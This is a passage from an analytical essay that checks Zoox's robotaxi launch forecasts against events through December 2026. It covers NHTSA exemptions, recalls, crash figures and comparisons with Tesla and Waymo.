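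Tesla has therefore done what Levinson thought was a long way off, in the literal sense that nobody sits in the car to take over. That doesn't show that it drives as safely as a human, because a company can remove the person before the system is reliable enough. Tesla's evidence of safety is thin. Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*, reports that Tesla's head of AI cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" in July 2026. An average human driver has a nearly even chance of driving that far without a police-reported crash. 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*, puts the driverless total at close to 2 million miles by the end of September. That is still less than 1% of the distance the rule of three requires for deaths. The 10 million autonomous miles that Tesla announced in December may include supervised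 driving.

NHTSA had recorded eight Cybercab crashes by mid-November, four of them in driverless cars, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Most were minor, and in some of them another driver hit the Tesla. Tesla's remote operators had caused some of the crashes across its wider robotaxi fleet, so people still had a part in the driving. "Not close to existing" now looks too pessimistic, but the crash reports don't resolve Levinson's doubt about safety either.

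Levinson had an interest in arguing that a robotaxi needs "significantly more hardware", because Zoox competes with Tesla and the argument helps justify Zoox's expensive vehicle. Andrej Karpathy, Tesla's former head of AI, had made the opposite case a month before Disrupt. He said Tesla's approach was easier to scale because the company used lidar while gathering data to train its software but left it off the cars it sold.

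### Zoox's own forecasts

Levinson was much more specific about Musk's forecasts than about Zoox's. At HumanX he said "we", and his next remark, that "we've been spending a lot of money", makes clear that he was including his own company. But the admission was general, and mentioned neither Zoox's 2020 target nor the 2021 date that followed it. He was more direct in August 2026, when he told Axios that Amazon, Zoox's buyer, had understood in 2020 that the project would need more time and capital than Zoox itself projected.

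His reasons explain well why such a project takes a long time. Google's programme took about 11 years to launch its first public driverless service, in 2020, and Zoox took about as long from its founding to launch its own. This suggests that the problem takes about a decade to solve, and that Zoox's unusual vehicle added less delay than its critics expected. The comparison slightly favours Zoox, which started later, when better sensors and computers were available and it could follow Google's example.

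Levinson's announcement in October 2024 that the vehicle was safe enough came 46 months into the slip, counting from the end of 2020. Public rides began 11 months later, and paid rides 11 months after that. Federal rules, which Levinson left out of his explanation at HumanX, could account for much of those last 22 months, but not for the first 46, when the vehicle was not ready by Zoox's own measure. Engineering the vehicle and proving it safe probably took most of those 46 months, though the cash crisis of 2020 and the pandemic must have accounted for some of them.

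Levinson has not explained why Zoox expected to finish so much sooner. Few of the difficulties he listed in 2025 were new. He told the Stanford audience in 2017 that nobody had solved this type of problem before, and Zoox kept its 2020 target for nearly two more years.

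## Launch dates against events (late 2024 to December 2026)

Zoox began giving launch dates again in October 2024. When Levinson declared the robotaxi safe enough in a speech that month, he said dozens of them would start running in San Francisco and Las Vegas "in the coming weeks", with employees as the first passengers, according to Korosec and OKane. The company said it would give free rides to selected "explorers" in early 2025, starting in Las Vegas, and then open the service to paying customers, according to The Deep Dive's *Amazon-Owned Zoox to Launch Robotaxi Service in San Francisco and Las Vegas* (2024).

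Zoox began the first stage on time. Wessling (2024) reported in *Zoox now testing its robotaxis in San Francisco* that by 12 November the company was testing the robotaxi in that city and had expanded its area in Las Vegas. "Dozens" was also a fair description of the fleet. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which summarizes the agency's inquiry into the vehicle, reports 64 robotaxis by the following August.

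The free public rides were late. Fortune reported that invited passengers started riding only a few weeks before Zoox opened the Las Vegas service to everyone on 10 September 2025. If "early 2025" means the first three months, the invited rides started four to five months late. Zoox did meet the looser schedule in AutoTechInsight's *Zoox to launch robo-taxi service in San Francisco and Las Vegas* (2024), which was a public rollout and expansion by 2026.

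The Las Vegas service was small. Zoox had about 50 vehicles across Las Vegas and San Francisco, and Las Vegas riders could travel only between set stops such as the Luxor hotel and Topgolf. San Francisco followed on 18 November 2025, with free rides for people admitted from a waitlist. In June 2026 Zoox added several landmarks there, including the Ferry Building, according to TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026). In 2017 Kentley-Klay had hoped to sit near that building and watch a Zoox vehicle collect a customer. Zoox added the landmark five and a half years late, counting from the end of 2020, and its rides there were still free.

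### Paid rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco

According to press coverage in March 2025, Zoox planned to launch a paid service in Las Vegas that year. It missed that target by a little over seven months.

Levinson gave a new launch forecast himself on 8 December 2025, at a Fortune conference in San Francisco. He expected paid rides to start in Las Vegas in early 2026 and in the San Francisco Bay Area later that year, and said both depended on federal and state approval (Gerut, 2025, *Amazon robotaxi service Zoox to start charging for rides in 2026*). This forecast is clearly his, unlike the 2020 and 2021 targets. It can also be checked, because it gives a place, a stage of service and a rough date.

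Zoox started charging for rides in Las Vegas on 10 August 2026, more than four months after the end of March. *Amazon's Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (Roy and Sriram, 2026) compared Zoox's prices to the "comfort" tier of other ride-hailing services, which usually costs 20% to 40% more than a standard ride.

Zoox's rides in San Francisco are still free. *Amazon-Owned Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service Across San Francisco* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the company extended its service to eight more neighbourhoods on 7 December 2026, but only for members of its Explorers programme, which has a waitlist, and gave no date for opening to everyone. To charge fares, Zoox needs a deployment permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles and approval from the California Public Utilities Commission. TechSpot reported in September that Zoox had applied for the permit and was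 not on the commission's list of companies allowed to charge. Carly Wyatt, a Zoox vice president, called it "a couple-month process" at the time. When the service expanded in December, Levinson's forecast for the Bay Area had just over three weeks left to come true, and looked very unlikely to.

### From self-certification to an exemption

US carmakers don't need federal approval before they put a new model on the road. They certify themselves that it meets the safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate afterwards. Many of those standards were written for vehicles with human drivers. One requires a brake pedal, and others cover mirrors and windscreen wipers. A company whose vehicle lacks these things can ask NHTSA for an exemption.

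In July 2022 Zoox announced that it had itself certified its robotaxi as meeting every applicable standard, which NHTSA said made it "an outlier in the industry". The agency ordered Zoox to explain its reasoning that September and opened a formal inquiry in March 2023, three weeks after the first employee ride on a public road. Agency staff inspected two of the vehicles and reported several apparent violations in December 2024.

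Six months later, Zoox requested an exemption without conceding that it needed one. In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), a letter dated 5 June, the company maintained that it had certified the vehicle in good faith under "a reasonable and logical reading" of the rules. NHTSA had previously accepted that a vehicle without a human driver needs no driver's seat and can do without some manual controls. Zoox thought the agency could settle the remaining questions by interpreting its own rules, but NHTSA held that an exemption was needed.

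The agency granted Zoox an exemption for demonstrations only on 4 August 2025, and Zoox opened to the public in Las Vegas five weeks later. NHTSA (2025) barred Zoox from earning fares and allowed no more than 50 vehicles on the road at a time until the company had reported on a full month of driving and met the agency to discuss it. Zoox also had to cover any label stating that the vehicle complied with federal standards. The exemption was due to expire on 4 August 2026.

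Zoox needed a different exemption to charge passengers, and it applied on 22 August 2025, according to NHTSA's *Zoox* (2026), the notice that invited public comment. NHTSA published that notice on 11 March 2026, more than six months after the application. In between, the agency had sent Zoox questions about the vehicle, the driving software and the operation of the service, and Zoox had replied in January. The exemption that NHTSA (2026) granted took effect on 31 July, four days before the old one expired. It covers parts of eight standards and lets Zoox deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of its two years.

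### How much of the delay was regulatory

Measured against Levinson's December forecast, nearly all of the delay was due to the wait for the exemption. Zoox was charging passengers ten days after the exemption took effect, so the vehicles, the app and the prices must have been more or less ready. Nevada does not seem to have held the company up either. The state had given interim approval by June 2025, and its transport regulator told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that August that it would issue the permit for paid rides once Zoox had submitted several remaining compliance items.

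But Levinson chose the date knowing that the decision was up to NHTSA. When he spoke, the application was three and a half months old and the agency had not yet asked for public comment. It had granted this kind of exemption to an autonomous vehicle only once before, and that vehicle carried no passengers, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). To meet his "early 2026" date, he needed a decision within about seven months of the application, but it took more than eleven. His warning about approvals was honest, but in giving a date he was still predicting what the regulator would do.

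Zoox needed that decision only because of the vehicle design it chose. Most robotaxis in the US comply with federal standards and need no exemption, as Sidley points out, because they are ordinary cars with added sensors and computers. If Zoox had listened to the engineers who wanted a steering wheel and pedals, and had also kept the mirrors and wipers, it could have charged fares in Las Vegas as soon as the state allowed it.

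The wait came so late because Zoox spent almost three years defending its certification before it asked for any exemption. This may also explain why its plan to charge fares in 2025 failed. A compliant vehicle could have earned fares without federal permission, so the plan made sense as long as Zoox expected its certification to stand. By March 2025, though, NHTSA had already told the company that its vehicle probably didn't comply.

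If Zoox had applied in July 2022 and NHTSA had taken the same eleven months, the exemption would have arrived in mid-2023, more than two years before the vehicle was carrying the public. That assumption is generous, because General Motors applied in 2022 for an exemption for the Cruise Origin, another vehicle without a steering wheel, and gave up on the vehicle in 2024 without having received one. The easier demonstration exemption was closed to Zoox at the time, because NHTSA did not extend that programme to US-built vehicles until April 2025. Self-certification also had the large advantage of letting Zoox run the robotaxi on public roads from February 2023 while the argument went on. It probably allowed Zoox to start driverless testing earlier but delayed when it could charge fares.

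Federal rules explain less of the delay in free rides. Zoox recalled its software three times in the spring of 2025, first for unexpected braking and then after collisions with a car on 8 April and an electric scooter on 8 May. It was fixing faults in the driving system during the months when it had planned to start carrying explorers. Nevada's interim approval and the first federal exemption both came later, so even a vehicle without those faults might have had to wait. It is unclear how much of the five-month delay was due to engineering problems and how much to regulation.

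### The service at the end of 2026

Zoox charges for rides only in Las Vegas and carries passengers for free in San Francisco, Austin and Miami. In November 2026 it started employee rides in Santa Monica and planned to open a public waitlist before the end of the year, according to Hall (2026), in *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica*. The robotaxi appeared on Atlanta's streets that month, without public rides, according to CBS News' *Zoox brings robotaxis to Atlanta, with public rides still to come* (2026).

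The Las Vegas service is more useful than when it was limited to fixed stops. In September, Zoox began serving the city's airport, the company's first, according to *Zoox launches first airport robotaxi service in major milestone* (Williams, 2026). Although Zoox set out to compete with Uber, people in Las Vegas have also been able to book a Zoox through Uber's app since 16 November, and the two companies plan to offer the same in Los Angeles in 2027.

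Levinson said in early December 2025 that the fleet had just passed 1 million miles. Insurance Journal's *Amazon’s Zoox to Levy Fares* (2026) reports that the fleet had passed 3 million before the first paid ride, so it drove about twice as far in the eight months in between as in all the time before.

Zoox still had only about 100 robotaxis in September 2026. Its factory in Hayward, California, can reportedly build up to 10,000 a year, and the company has leased two more buildings nearby, according to Maxwell. Nevada's limit might be holding the fleet back, since Zoox asked the state for no more than 100 vehicles in the first year of its permit, according to the Nevada Transportation Authority's *Notice of Application* (2025). The factory's capacity and the federal limit of 2,500 vehicles a year are both far above the fleet's current size. Zoox may also have been waiting for a newer version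 of the robotaxi meant for large-scale production. It introduced that version in June 2026, according to Moon's *Amazon Zoox's latest robotaxi looks (marginally) less like a toy car* (2026).

Levinson told the Fortune audience in December 2025 that Zoox would not earn enough to matter to Amazon for at least several more years. That forecast is credible because Zoox had 100 vehicles.

### Recalls and crashes

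About two weeks before the commercial exemption, Zoox recalled its entire fleet, then 105 vehicles. One of them had driven into thick smoke at the scene of a fire. It braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, and a Zoox employee at a remote centre guided it out in reverse. The software could fail to detect heavy smoke, according to the recall report that Maxwell describes.

The hazard was foreseeable, since the 2025 exemption had already prohibited Zoox from operating the vehicles in heavy smoke. But that rule works only if the vehicle can recognize smoke. The fault shows that Zoox's internal finding of readiness, 20 months earlier, had missed a problem in a situation where people's lives are already at risk, though it doesn't prove that the robotaxi is more dangerous overall than a human driver.

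The crash figures are harder to use. By 17 August 2026 NHTSA had logged 156 crashes involving Zoox vehicles in autonomous mode, few of which hurt anyone. In one, in San Francisco in January 2026, a robotaxi hit a car door as the driver was opening it, injuring the driver. Zoox said the vehicle had identified the door but could not avoid it. Dividing 156 by 3 million miles would give a misleadingly high crash rate, because the crashes probably include those of the test Highlanders, whose miles are not in the total. The count also includes minor contacts and crashes that other drivers caused.

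The eight standards covered by NHTSA's exemption concern equipment such as brakes, lights and glass, so a vehicle can match all of them and still drive badly. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the systems on the Zoox "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle", but that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving would work properly, according to Reuters' *Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis* (2026). NHTSA therefore attached extra reporting duties and kept the power to withdraw the exemption.

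Waymo also recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026, after its cars failed to recognize freeway construction zones or closed ramps in more than a dozen incidents. The recalls are therefore weak evidence of which company is ahead, though Waymo found its faults over far more miles of driving.

### Waymo as a test

Waymo, which opened to the public in 2020 with converted cars, offers a rough check on how much of Zoox's delay any robotaxi company would have faced. Both companies took about 11 years to reach their first public ride.

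After that, the comparison looks worse for Zoox, which carried passengers for eleven months without being allowed to charge them. This part of the delay is attributable to Zoox because it needed an exemption. Waymo's cars, which have steering wheels and pedals, did not need one, and neither did Cruise's converted cars.

Waymo's fleet is much larger than Zoox's, probably in large part because Waymo converts existing cars and Zoox builds its own. In December 2025, Fortune reported that Waymo had more than 2,000 vehicles and Zoox about 50. By September 2026, Waymo had nearly 4,000 and Zoox about 100. Both fleets had roughly doubled, so Waymo's was still about 40 times as large. Waymo can buy its cars from a manufacturer, while Zoox has to build each one and, until July 2026, needed NHTSA's permission for every vehicle it added. Waymo's five-year lead also explains some of the gap.

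Las Vegas is the one market where Zoox was ahead of Waymo, the industry's leader. Zoox chose the city in 2019 and applied to the state by January 2025. On 20 August 2026, ten days after Zoox started charging passengers there, Nevada approved Waymo's application to carry paying passengers, according to the Nevada Transportation Authority (2026). Zoox may not stay ahead for long, because the state approved up to 1,000 vehicles for Waymo and 5,000 for Tesla in their first year.

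NHTSA is now rewriting all eight standards from which it exempted Zoox's robotaxi, and Sidley expects exemptions to matter less in the long run. Companies that copy the design should therefore have an easier time than Zoox, which was delayed partly because it was the first to ask.
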